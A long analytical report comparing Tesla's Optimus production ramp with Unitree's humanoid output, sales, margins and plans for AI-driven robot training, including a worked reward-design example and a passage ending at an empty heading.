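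The third is whether Unitree's robots or Optimus can do unfamiliar work alone. Wang and Musk both accept that humanoids cannot yet do this in general, but they disagree about how much that matters in the meantime. The case for Unitree holds even if the wait is long, because Knuhtsen and colleagues expect simple work to pay even under full teleoperation. Wang hopes the wait will be only a year or two. A delay would weaken the case for Tesla much more, since on that view robots that need an operator or a script have little value. People who hold it expect Optimus to get there first, by late 2027 if Musk's timetable holds. Someone who rejects the two-company contest would expect narrow jobs such as moving bins and sorting car parts to spread first, and would not be surprised if neither company built the first robot that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

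Musk's promised video of Optimus, due by about 21 December, could show that the robot works without a script. To show generalisation, Tesla would also have to disclose which tasks, objects and places were in the training data.

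## How far Tesla had got towards 20,000 robots a week

By 21 October 2026 Tesla had built its first robots on the new Optimus line in Fremont, but it had not published how many. The best estimate, from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, is that output in August was several hundred a week, roughly 2% of the rate in TechRadar's headline.

### From construction to early ramp

Each quarter Tesla publishes a table of its factories, giving the product, installed capacity and a short status. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Optimus as "Construction" in both California and Texas, with a dash under capacity. Lambert reported that Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May and moved workers and engineers from those cars, along with dozens more from the Model Y, to the robot programme. In July the status was still "Construction". By October Fremont, in California, had reached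 "Early Ramp", still with no capacity listed.

Tesla's stated purpose for the lines became more modest. In the spring it was installing them "in anticipation of volume production". In July it wrote "in anticipation of production in 2026", which added a date but dropped "volume". Tesla met that second aim two months before the end of the year. 易 adds that Tesla considers its manufacturing process good enough for a commercial product.

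The lack of a capacity figure for Optimus probably means little by itself. Tesla also gave no figure for its driverless taxi, the Cybercab, while it was in "Pilot Production", and listed more than 125,000 a year only after moving it to "Production". But Tesla does publish figures for battery plants that are just starting to ramp up, with a note that these include capacity it only expects to have, so it could have done the same for Optimus.

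Even a capacity figure would have revealed little about output. The Cybercab line's capacity of 125,000 a year is about 2,500 a week, enough to build 1,000 in two or three days. On 3 December, at least five months after production began, Tesla told shareholders that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Some may have gone to other states, but the gap between capacity and the Texas count is too wide for that to explain much of it.

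### The target of 1,000 a week

A million robots a year is 20,000 a week if Fremont runs for 50 weeks a year. The table compares that rate with the lower ones in The Information's report, as Lambert relayed them. It counts "a few dozen" as 36 and "several hundred" as 400, and the last column assumes the line runs day and night.

| | Robots a week | Share of 20,000 | Hands a week | One robot every |
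|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 36 | 0.2% | 72 | 4.7 hours |
| August 2026 | 400 | 2% | 800 | 25 minutes |
| Goal for the end of 2026 | 1,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 10 minutes |
| Design capacity | 20,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 30 seconds |

On 7 October, Schurman (2026) wrote in *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up*, on the technology site BGR, that Tesla expected to make more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of the year. That would be about ten times its second-quarter output.

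Both halves of that sentence differ from the earlier reporting. The summary of The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* describes a roughly tenfold increase that had already happened, from a few dozen robots a week to several hundred. An increase from a few dozen to 1,000 would be nearly thirtyfold.

Schurman also treated a goal for factory capacity as a production forecast. According to Lambert, managers wanted an automated line that could make over 1,000 robots a week. Tesla could finish that line by December and still build far fewer robots because it was waiting for parts. The goal came from inside the company through unnamed sources, so Tesla has made no public promise that investors could hold it to.

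The August figure is hard to reconcile with Tesla's timetable. In July Tesla had yet to start production at Fremont, and in October it described the robots from the high-volume line as the first of production quality. Several hundred robots a week in between would be a lot for a line that had barely started. Tesla may have built them on test equipment, or on finished sections of the new line, and not counted them as production. The sources may also have been describing the best weeks. The estimate is good enough to show that Tesla was far below 20,000 a week, but not whether the true rate was 200 or 600.

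Schurman also reported that Tesla converted the factory space in 46 days. Those 46 days cannot have covered the whole conversion, because the old lines stopped in early May and Tesla was still installing the new ones in July.

If the estimates are roughly right, the growth Tesla needs is conceivable. To go from 400 robots a week at the end of August to 1,000 at the end of December, it would have to double output about every three months. It would then have to double output about every ten weeks to reach 20,000 by the end of October 2027, the earliest date consistent with Musk's "at least a year". Tesla's output had recently grown faster than that, but output is much easier to multiply when it is only a few dozen robots, because skilled workers can assemble them from parts that suppliers make in small batches.

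### The scarcest part

A short formula captures Musk's point that the scarcest part limits output. Suppose each robot needs n₁ of the first part, n₂ of the second and so on, and that s₁, s₂ and so on are the numbers of usable parts that arrive each week. Without stock left over from earlier weeks, the most robots the factory can finish in a week, Q, is

Q = min(s₁/n₁, s₂/n₂, …, sₖ/nₖ)

where k is the number of different parts.

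An imaginary robot needs only two hands, 30 gear sets and one battery pack. In one week, its factory receives 1,200 hands, 12,000 gear sets and 5,000 battery packs. That is enough hands for 600 robots, gear sets for 400 and battery packs for 5,000, so the factory builds 400. More hands alone would not raise output, and doubling the supply of gear sets would raise it only to 600, because the factory would then run out of hands.

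Only usable parts count towards output. Lambert, describing The Information's report, mentions misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers who cannot maintain quality at high volume. If a quarter of the gear sets in the example fail inspection, output falls to 300, even if the supplier ships as many as before.

Each robot has about 10,000 parts, so even a small risk of running out of each one adds up. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being available in a given week, and shortages were independent, the chance of having every part would be about 37% (0.9999^10,000). Tesla's real odds should be better, because it can keep spare stock and the 10,000 probably includes many identical screws. Cars also have many parts, but most of their suppliers have made similar ones for decades. On Tesla's July call, Musk said that the difficulty of a production ramp is proportional to how new the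 parts are, and that everything on Optimus is new.

Chips could become the scarcest part later. Musk said in July that Tesla would not have enough AI chips to scale Optimus unless it built its own chip factory, the Terafab. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December Tesla was still aiming for volume production there in late 2028. Musk expects to be making Optimus at scale a year before that.

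The two dates are compatible if existing suppliers can provide enough chips for the first year or so. They already provide computers for the roughly 35,000 cars Tesla builds each week, so they may be able to supply chips for 20,000 robots a week. Musk has not said at what production rate the chips would run out.

### Hands, gears and wear

At full capacity, Fremont would have to finish a hand every 15 seconds. According to Schurman, the hands and forearms still take a lot of manual assembly, and some of the automated stations for the hands are not accurate or consistent enough.

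A rough calculation suggests that labour alone would not stop Tesla. If workers need 30 seconds for each of the 100 or so screws and small components in a hand, one hand takes about 50 minutes, and 40,000 hands a week would occupy about 830 full-time workers. Forearms, inspection and repairs would add to that. Tesla could afford that many workers, though relying on them would defeat the purpose of a highly automated line. Making every hand equally precise and durable is probably harder than finding people to build them.

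The gears are part of that problem. Gears in a robot's finger can turn a tiny motor's fast, weak spin into a slower, stronger movement. As the teeth wear, the joint loosens and the fingertip no longer ends up exactly where the software sends it. Lambert reported that Tesla's custom gears still raised reliability concerns in October. At the shareholder meeting in December, someone raised the problem of supplying the many millions of these gears that a million robots would need. Musk answered that Tesla was working on new ways to make them, but he named no suppliers.

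Wear also affects production, because replacement hands come from the same supply as hands for new robots. If hands lasted only a month and Tesla had 10,000 robots practising in its Optimus Academy, those robots would use up 20,000 hands a month, or about 4,600 a week. Building 1,000 new robots a week would take only 2,000. Tesla has not disclosed how long its hands last, and a month was Musk's example of what he wants to avoid, but the calculation shows why he wants to solve durability before full production.

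### Building the line before finishing the robot

Musk said in October that most of the million-a-year production line was in place, while parts of the robot's design were still changing. 易 reports that most of the electromechanical design has settled, with the hand as the main exception. According to Lambert's September article, the third-version robots Tesla was building were not the version it plans to sell, which has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests.

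Because of this overlap, a redesigned finger can make some production equipment useless, such as clamps that hold parts in exact positions, machines set up for particular movements, and moulds at the suppliers' factories. The supplier then has to make new samples, and Tesla has to test them before large orders can start.

Tesla still has good reasons to accept the cost. Some faults only appear when workers build hundreds of robots, and Tesla also wants the early robots for training data. If it waited for a final design, it would start learning how to manufacture the robot a year or more later. How much equipment it will have to replace depends mostly on how much the hand's design still changes.

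Tesla plans to put its next AI chip, AI5, into Optimus around April 2027. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) puts the start of the chip's production in the second quarter of 2027, which begins in April. If the chip were a few months late, Tesla would have to choose between building more robots with the older computer and increasing production more slowly.

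Money may also have affected the pace. In October, Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, 易 reported. It did not identify which projects would receive less, so the cut may have nothing to do with Optimus.

### Earlier targets and what happened

| Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 robots in 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
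| 50,000 robots in 2026 | Out of reach |
| Unveil the third version in the first quarter of 2026 | Missed, with no new date |
| Start the first production line before the end of 2026 | Met by 21 October |
| Deliver to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

A 2025 article on longportapp.cn gives both production totals and relays reports that Musk had given up on the first, mainly because of the robot's hand. In January 2026, Hawkins, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, thought it unlikely that Tesla had built 5,000. Later figures support that judgement. Building 5,000 robots in a year requires about 100 a week, and Tesla was reportedly building only a few dozen a week in the spring of 2026. Unless production had slowed sharply over the winter, Tesla missed the target by a wide margin.

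The target for 2026 was ten times larger and required 1,000 robots a week from the first week of January. Even if Tesla had built 1,000 a week from the start of August, it would have made only about 22,000 by the end of the year, and its actual total must be far lower.

Tesla also promised in January to show the third version, with a new hand, by the end of March. It then moved the date to July or August, and later suggested that a demonstration video might come first. Musk still gave no date at the December meeting, when the unveiling was eight months late, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026). Tesla had by then been building third-version robots for months.

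Tesla did meet its January forecast that the first production line would start before the end of the year. It seems to have been better at predicting when it would open a line than how many robots it would make.

On 3 December Musk repeated his forecast of a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, but Hale points out that he did not say how many robots that meant. "At scale" could therefore mean 2,000 a week or 20,000. Musk did not promise a million robots in 2027. 中财网 reports that he thinks manufacturing at scale is at least ten times harder than design.

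Accounts of when people will be able to have an Optimus at home are less consistent. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the robot could reach homes in roughly a year. 中财网 says Musk tells friends who want to buy one that they will have to wait about a year. Either way, the first home robots would arrive at about the same time as the first deliveries to industrial customers. Musk had also told investors in October to expect no large sales in 2027. A few robots in the homes of friends or employees would fit all of these statements, but ordinary retail sales would not.

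### A slow start that Tesla had predicted

Tesla had warned investors to expect a slow start. On the July call, Musk said production would follow an S-curve, in which output grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off near the line's capacity. He said the first part would be "quite flat and long" because the parts were so new. Asked on an earlier call when Optimus production would begin, he said he needed to "inject some reality into the situation", The Information reported. A rate of several hundred robots a week in August was in line with those warnings.

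The warning makes the early numbers weak evidence in either direction, because output is low both at the start of a successful ramp and when a company has a problem it cannot solve. To tell which is happening, an outsider would need to know whether the same part keeps holding up production or Tesla fixes one shortage and moves on to the next. The hand reportedly contributed to the missed target for 2025 and was still the main hardware problem in October 2026. That is a bad sign, although Tesla has redesigned the hand since missing that target and may be dealing with different faults.

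Tesla's record with cars gives its supporters a better argument, because the Model 3's slow start was a poor guide to later production. Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 and got there about six months late, after a period that Musk called "production hell". In the second quarter of 2026 it built 442,936 Model 3s and Model Ys, about 34,000 a week across its factories.

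The Optimus target is still harder to reach than that comparison suggests. Fremont's installed capacity for the Model 3 and Model Y is just over 550,000 a year, or 11,000 a week. Tesla wants to build almost twice as many robots there, with an unfinished design and suppliers who are new to the work. A robot is much smaller than a car, so it needs less space and material, but that does little to ease the supply of precision gears.

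The Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, is a less encouraging precedent. Tesla lists capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year, but in the second quarter of 2026 it built only 8,822 vehicles of all models other than the Model 3 and Model Y. Even if all of them had been Cybertrucks, the line would have run at under 30% of capacity, more than two years after the first deliveries. Weak demand is the most likely reason. Demand could also limit Optimus after Tesla has solved its supply problems, because other companies will order 20,000 robots a week only if the robots do enough useful work to justify the price.

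## How many robots Unitree had built, how, and for whom

On 12 August 2026, a week before its shares began trading, Unitree announced that it had built about 18,000 humanoids. The total includes only two-legged robots, not wheeled ones, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It counts all production since the first H1 in 2023, including robots that Unitree kept or had not yet shipped.

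In June, Unitree announced that it had built more than 11,000 G1s. That total covers every G1 built since the model came out in 2024. Gasgoo calls it a surge from 6,500 robots in 2025, but the 6,500 matches Unitree's own figure for all the humanoids, not just G1s, that it built in that one year.

### Built, shipped and sold

Unitree built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. When an article gives "more than 5,500" for that year, the number is shipments. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives both 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025 and more than 5,500 shipped in 2025 alone. Unitree sold few humanoids before 2025 (five in 2023 and 412 in 2024), but subtracting the shipments from the sales total would make that number look even smaller.

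About 1,000 of the robots built in 2025 were still with Unitree at the end of the year, and that number seems to have grown since. Allowing for a few hundred from earlier years, Unitree had built roughly 7,000 robots by the start of 2026. To reach 18,000 by 12 August, it must have built about 11,000 more in 32 weeks, or around 340 a week.

Unitree shipped robots more slowly than it built them. The research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) estimates that it shipped 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would bring its total to about 11,800 by the end of June. That estimate is plausible, because Knuhtsen and colleagues heard in early June that Unitree was a few weeks from shipping its 10,000th. If shipments then continued at the same pace, Unitree had shipped about 13,200 robots by the day of the announcement and still had to ship nearly 5,000 of those it had built.

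Some of those 5,000 would be Unitree's own test and show robots, and others would be stock. Unitree plans production each month based on expected sales and keeps a safety reserve, according to its share prospectus of May 2026. SAG's estimate may be too low, as Unitree argued Omdia's estimate for 2025 was. But if SAG's estimate is about right, the figure of 18,000 is more than a third higher than the number of robots customers had received.

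According to SAG, Unitree accounted for 31% of the world's humanoid shipments in the first half of the year, which Gasgoo describes as a leading position. But Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that SAG and another research firm, IDC, both found that AgiBot had shipped more. AgiBot also makes wheeled robots, so the ranking may depend on which machines the firms counted.

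Yicai Global's report on Unitree's third-quarter results gives revenue and profit but no newer robot count. Extrapolating at 340 robots a week gives a total of between 23,000 and 24,000 by early December, but that rate may not have held, since Unitree's revenue fell slightly between the second and third quarters.

### A year at Unitree and a week at Tesla

In February, Unitree expected to ship between 10,000 and 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to TechNode's *Unitree CEO says robot capability comparable to 10-year-old* (2026). The upper figure averages about 385 a week, whereas Tesla hopes its Fremont line will eventually reach its design capacity of about 20,000 a week. By the end of June, Unitree was on course to ship about 12,000 for the year, near the bottom of its range.

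What the two companies were actually building looks much more alike.

| | Unitree | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids built in all | About 18,000 by 12 August 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Production rate in 2026 | About 340 a week, January to mid-August | Several hundred a week in August, from unnamed sources |
| Planned capacity | 1,500 a week | 20,000 a week |
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 5,632 | None |

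Tesla may have been building robots about as fast as Unitree in August. The evidence for Unitree is much better, because it has announced totals and sold thousands of robots to people who can inspect them.

Unitree's planned capacity depends on a new factory that it expects to take two years to build. Gasgoo reports that the factory is designed to make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 robot dogs a year. The prospectus gives a budget of 624 million yuan (about $92 million) for it. Even at full capacity, the factory would make fewer than a tenth as many humanoids as Tesla wants to make at Fremont.

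The two companies' robots also differ too much to compare by unit count alone. The G1, which makes up most of Unitree's total, is 127 centimetres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, according to Business Case Weekly's *BCW 35*. That is about the height of an eight-year-old, while Optimus is roughly adult-sized. Hands with fingers are optional on the G1, and a laboratory studying balance can do without them. Unitree would surely build fewer robots if every one needed hands as advanced as those Tesla wants for Optimus.

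The G1 and Optimus are also meant for different work. A G1 needs to be programmable and to survive a researcher's experiments. Tesla wants Optimus to work factory shifts, which requires far more strength and durability. An Optimus that met Tesla's goals would therefore be a bigger achievement than a G1, but Tesla had yet to show that its early robots met them.

### People at winding machines

According to the prospectus, Unitree assembles its robots and their most important components itself, buys other parts made to order and outsources some processing. But most of the workers on its assembly lines come from outside contractors. Unitree had 516 employees at the end of 2025, including 184 in research and development. It paid the contractors 68 million yuan that year, three and a half times as much as in 2024.

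*The King of Unitree* (Tang and Huang, 2026) traces much of that growth to the 2025 Spring Festival Gala, where a dance by Unitree's robots brought in a rush of orders. Unitree had built only a few hundred humanoids by then. It moved to a bigger plant and hired large numbers of outside workers as a stopgap.

The entrepreneur Josef Chen toured the Hangzhou factory in early November 2026. *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (Chen, 2026) describes one or two new automated lines in the building where Unitree makes its actuators. On the rest of the floor, people operated old-fashioned winding machines, which wrap copper wire around motor cores. Chen did not know what share of the motors came from the automated lines.

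Chen supports this impression with figures from the prospectus, which describes assembly as "currently mainly manual". Unitree's machinery had a total book value of about $1.7 million at the end of 2025. The company made almost 32,000 robots of all kinds that year, so it had roughly $50 of machinery per robot. About 26,000 of the robots were dogs, and the rest roughly match the 6,500 humanoids that Unitree reported.

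The $50 figure probably makes production look more primitive than it is, because book values fall as machines age and suppliers own the equipment that cuts and moulds bought-in parts. Labour costs are a better guide. Chen puts labour, including outside workers, at 8% of Unitree's robot production costs in 2025, materials at 82% and overheads at 10%.

Other figures in the prospectus support that share. Unitree's revenue and profit margin imply that the products it sold in 2025 cost about 670 million yuan to make, and the contractors' bill was about 10% of that. This percentage should be a little above 8%, because the contractors also worked on several thousand robots that Unitree built but had not sold by the end of the year.

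Unitree's labour is so cheap that automation saves it very little money. Chen reports that Unitree expects its new motor line to remove 57% of the labour from each motor but make one complete robot model only 1.7% cheaper. Chen estimates that at American wages the robots would cost about 50% more to make, and labour would account for about 40% of that cost. An American company therefore has a much stronger reason to automate, and Chen concludes that the machines that build robots will be Western.

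Even with no workers at all, a Western factory making Unitree's robots would save only the 8% of costs that Unitree spends on labour. Materials make up about 80%, and Knuhtsen and colleagues found that parts in China can cost 20 to 40% less than Western ones. At Western prices, the materials alone would cost more than Unitree now pays for materials, labour and overheads together. Automation could make a Western company competitive with other Western companies, but to match Unitree's costs, it would also have to buy its parts in China or find a cheaper design.

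Building by hand also suits a product that keeps changing and, as Chen observes, "a product without a job changes every year". A worker can switch to a different motor once someone explains the new steps, while an automated line may need new tools. Tang and Huang spoke to a supplier that has a special team to respond to Unitree's design changes within three to four weeks. Another supplier's first order was for just ten sets of parts. Wang has called it "pure illusion" to think volume alone will bring costs down, and he looks for savings in the design first.

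Tesla has taken the opposite risk with its highly automated line. If the hand's design settles soon, Tesla can increase production much faster than a company that has to recruit and train people, but if the design keeps changing, Unitree's approach will look wiser.

Unitree has a stronger reason to automate for quality than to save on wages. An employee told Tang and Huang that most of the quality inspectors come from outside firms and mainly check appearance, and that materials vary from batch to batch. Another said that customers used to return robots for repair at an "extremely high" rate, but that Unitree could now at least expect a robot to last through its warranty of six months or a year. TechNode reports that Wang listed low production yields for core components among the main obstacles to wider use of robots. A machine that winds every motor the same way could improve yields even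 if it didn't cut labour costs.

The new factory's planned capacity for humanoids and robot dogs is about six times Unitree's 2025 output. Reaching it with today's manual methods would take about six times as many workers. The number could be lower, because Chen calculates that labour per robot has roughly halved since 2023, mostly through larger scale, standard procedures and practice.

### Who bought the humanoids

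Research and education provided three quarters of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Chen, citing Unitree's replies to the Shanghai exchange. Factories and other industrial work provided under 5%, and everything else, including performances, rental and reception work, provided about a fifth. Unitree's "industry" category is misleading, because half or more of it is robots giving guided tours at companies.

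The Robot Report, a trade publication, gave a similar breakdown by number of robots, with about 70% going to universities and research institutions. *Humanoid Robots in 2026* warns that the exact percentages are hard to reconcile with public filings, but industry's share is very small in all the versions. The mix had not changed much a year later. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026), a report on the third-quarter results, says the robots are mainly used for commercial shows and research, and not yet at scale in production.

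Shows and rentals are probably the least secure part of this business. A company that hires out dancing robots needs new ones only while audiences find them novel. Unitree warns in the prospectus that cooling demand for rentals could lead to price competition among manufacturers.

Research demand is sturdier. Chen's host at the factory said Amazon was also among the large technology companies that buy the robots. Foreign customers accounted for 44% of Unitree's core revenue in 2025, down from 56% in 2024. Their share fell because sales in China grew even faster than sales abroad, which more than tripled.

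The few industrial customers seem to be testing the robots. Knuhtsen and colleagues found one company using 30 G1s and several using five or six. Unitree has also tried its robots in its own factory. In February it published a video of a humanoid doing assembly there, work that the prospectus treats as a pilot.

Unitree writes in its prospectus that there are so few because, in many industrial settings, human workers, conventional industrial robots and other automated equipment are better value. This seems to conflict with the calculation by Knuhtsen and colleagues that a G1 moving bins can already be cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour. Both could be right, because the calculation covers one undemanding job, with light bins and long pauses, at an American wage, while Unitree was writing about industry in general and sells mostly in China.

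The sales figures are good evidence that people want a cheap humanoid to study, program and put on stage. They show very little about demand for the work it can do, because a professor who publishes three papers using a G1 has had good value from it even if it never does paid work. Warehouse orders would be better evidence of that demand, especially repeat orders from companies that had already used the robots for a year.

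### Prices and profits

Humanoids turned Unitree from a small, loss-making company into a profitable one in two years. The average prices in the table are humanoid revenue divided by the number of humanoids sold. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Humanoid revenue (million yuan) | 3 | 107 | 868 |
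| Average price (yuan) | 593,000 | 260,000 | 166,000 |
| Gross margin on humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Company's net profit (million yuan) | −11 | 95 | 278 |
| Net profit without one-off items (million yuan) | −18 | 78 | 591 |

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 36% between 2024 and 2025, partly because sales shifted towards the smaller G1. Business Case Weekly emphasizes a 72% fall between 2023 and 2025, but that comparison is less informative because the 2023 average covers only five robots, all large H1s. The average humanoid sold in 2025 cost about $24,500, nearly twice the G1's current starting price, so many customers must have bought larger models or versions with extras.

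The newsletter adds that gross margin improved as prices fell. Unitree's overall margin rose from 44% to 60%, but figures in 郑 (2026), *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, show that its humanoid margin dropped each year. Robot dogs became more profitable over the same period. The 63% humanoid margin is still remarkably high for a manufacturer. It implies that the average humanoid cost about $9,000 to make, close to the $8,976 that Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated for the parts of a G1.

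Unitree lost 11 million yuan in 2023, so Business Case Weekly is also wrong that the company has made a profit every year since 2020. The two profit figures for 2025 are far apart mainly because of a 349 million yuan charge for shares issued to an employee incentive scheme. The charge took no cash out of the company, so the higher figure gives a better idea of how the business was doing.

Unitree's October 2026 results showed reported net profit up 270% over the first nine months of the year and recurring net profit down 19%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). Reported profit rose so steeply because the same charge had lowered the 2025 figure. Recurring profit, which excludes one-off items, fell despite much higher sales.

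Unitree's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 1.82 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was 665 million yuan, up 70% from a year earlier but down about 9% from the second quarter. Net profit for the quarter was 113 million yuan, about half the second quarter's 224 million, according to 财经网's *宇树科技发布第三季度报告* (2026). The weaker quarter could be an early sign that demand from laboratories is running out, but one quarter isn't enough to show it.

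Most of the pressure on profit came from Unitree's decision to spend more on research and development. It spent 127 million yuan in the third quarter, three and a half times as much as a year earlier and close to the 145 million it spent in all of 2025. Yicai Global reports that the money went mainly to AI models, computing power, more researchers and new products. Unitree also plans to spend about 2 billion yuan from its share sale on AI models, more than three times the budget for the new factory.

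## How each company planned for its robots to learn

Unitree and Tesla both need robots that can handle new tasks and surroundings. Wang said in August 2026 that, with enough training data, an AI model could manage a task almost every time in one fixed setting, but that its success rate fell badly when the object or surroundings changed slightly, 凤凰网 reported. Unitree also had to retrain its robots for every new task, according to Fortune (2026). Unitree plans to rely more on general AI models for that work, while Tesla plans to build thousands of robots and let them practise.

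### Unitree's self-evolving loop

Wang gave his fullest description of the loop at the World Robot Conference. In 雷峰网's edited text of the speech, it goes like this:

1. Unitree's staff give the AI rules, constraints, tools and some of their own experience.
2. The AI searches the internet for new papers and good open-source robot software.
3. A coding agent, which is an AI model that writes and runs programs with little supervision, writes control code for the robot.
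4. The agent's code runs in simulation, where a virtual robot trains with it.
5. The code goes onto a real robot for testing.
6. AI models and people score the result.
7. The coding agent receives the scores, revises its code and starts again.

Wang called this the simplest version and expected the real system to be more complicated.

The loop improves Unitree's development process, so a G1 in a customer's laboratory would get better only when it received new software. The general AI model at the centre of the loop doesn't have to change, because it can use a poor score to write a better program. Xinhua calls V1.0 a "large model", so Unitree may also intend to train its own model on the results, but Wang has neither confirmed nor ruled this out in his public descriptions.

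Wang expects the loop to speed up as general models improve, which they do every month. The loop could also use more kinds of data than people can sort by hand, and more robots in use would send back more test results, according to a longer copy of 雷峰网's text. The robots' growing stock of skills would help too. Unitree has the least control over the general models, since other companies make the leading ones. Wang said it was unrealistic for a young company like Unitree to build the same models as the top laboratories, according to *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026), Chinese technology publication 极客公园's report on the October speech.

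In autumn 2026 the loop was still a research project. Wang said that coding agents were already fairly good at writing simple training algorithms, so Unitree had probably tried some of the steps. There is no sign that it had published a paper, code or a test result from the whole loop by early December. Unitree had released several other AI models over the previous year, so it was more likely to have few results from the loop than to be hiding a success.

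### Teaching a robot to balance

Step 4 usually relies on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which the system learns to repeat behaviour that scores well. Somebody has to write the scoring formula, and engineers often rewrite it many times. A language model can do this work instead.

The task is to keep a humanoid standing while someone pushes it. The language model starts with a formula that rewards an upright torso:

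score = cos(tilt)

Here, tilt is the angle between the torso and the vertical, so a perfectly upright robot scores 1. Thousands of virtual robots practise and soon score almost 1, but they do it by dropping to their knees, where they are hard to knock over. The language model reads the training records and finds that the torso is 0.45 metres above the ground when it should be at 0.75. It adds a penalty:

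score = cos(tilt) − 2 × |height − 0.75|

Now the robots stand up. On a real robot, however, the legs shake, because the program keeps its balance with a stream of tiny, violent corrections that the virtual motors could handle. The language model adds a second penalty:

score = cos(tilt) − 2 × |height − 0.75| − 0.2 × jerkiness

Jerkiness measures how much the motor commands change from one moment to the next. The table gives each behaviour's score under the three formulas.

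| Behaviour | Tilt | Height | Jerkiness | First formula | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 1° | 0.45 m | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Standing, legs shaking | 3° | 0.74 m | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Standing calmly | 5° | 0.73 m | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The first formula gives the three behaviours almost the same score, and the second scores the shaking robot slightly better than the calm one. In both cases training worked as intended but produced the wrong behaviour. An AI that judged the result by its own formula could have accepted the kneeling robot, while a person watching would have rejected it at once. This is a good reason to keep people in step 6, at least until the AI can judge a video of the test as reliably as they do.

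### From Eureka to real robots

The best-known early version of this method is *Eureka* (2023), by Ma and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's code. GPT-4 wrote 16 scoring formulas, and a virtual robot trained with each. GPT-4 then received the best formula, along with statistics from its training run, and wrote 16 more. The process ran for five rounds. Across 29 tasks and ten types of robot, GPT-4's formulas beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

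Eureka covered only part of Unitree's loop. The researchers themselves defined what counted as success, and the main results came from simulation. In *DrEureka* (2024), much the same team moved on to hardware, including Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The language model now also chose how much to vary friction, motor strength and other physics in the simulation, so that the dog would learn to cope with a range of conditions. The dog walked 34% faster and 20% further than one trained with settings that people had chosen. It also learned to walk on a yoga ball.

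*STRIDE* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to virtual humanoids, which are closer to Unitree's kind of robot. AI agents wrote the scoring formulas, ran the training and revised the formulas. *STRIDE* reported better results than Eureka's, but again did not include a test on a real robot.

By September 2026, general models could also control some robots directly. *7项评测领先开源模型，宇树科技开源具身基座模型让人形机器人“理解世界”* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 中金在线, describes a test with a real robot arm. Told to put a toy block in a bowl, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in eight. The gap is too wide to be luck, even with such a small sample, and it supports Wang's belief that a robot's abilities can depend heavily on which general model it uses.

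Wang's own experiments with GPT-6 Astra were of this kind. In the painting test, the robot also changed colours and washed its brushes without being programmed to, 新浪网 reports. Wang said that such models were now good at planning and navigation but still made mistakes when the robot had to handle objects, especially in precise assembly.

Success at painting is only indirect evidence for the loop, in which the large model writes a program beforehand that the robot can run without it. The success shows that the model can work out much of what a robot should do, which would also help it write the program.

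### Why testing on real robots slows the loop

According to a September article on 凤凰网, a program that works perfectly in simulation may fail even to pick up a real object, because small differences in material, friction and lighting change the result. Wang gave a more general reason in August, saying that a language model receives text exactly as someone typed it, while a robot's sensors and motors add small errors every time it looks or moves. He told the October conference that this problem could soon be solved.

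Varying the simulated physics, as DrEureka did, helps most when the simulation is already roughly right. A floor is fairly easy to model, but a towel or a soft fingertip pressing on a cup is harder because it changes shape. The loop should therefore help with walking and balance before it helps with housework. Unitree was already ahead in walking and balance, because in 2025 it began using a pre-trained model for whole-body movement, which lets it train many movements in batches.

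Suppose an old program succeeds 80% of the time and a new one 90%. Unitree would need to test each version about 200 times on a real robot to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If each attempt takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, one robot would need almost seven hours per version.

A human engineer might spend two working days on the code, followed by an hour of simulation and those seven hours of testing, for a total of about 24 hours. An AI that writes the code in ten minutes cuts the total to about eight hours, making development three times as fast. A later model that writes the same code instantly will save only another ten minutes.

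Extra robots would help much more at that point, since 50 of them could finish the 200 attempts in eight minutes. Unitree is unusually well placed to do this because it builds the robots itself and has a large stock. It would still need people to reset the objects and repair broken hands, unless the robots learned to do those jobs too. A better simulator would also help, because the AI could discard more bad programs before anyone tried them on a robot.

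### What Unitree measured on its own models

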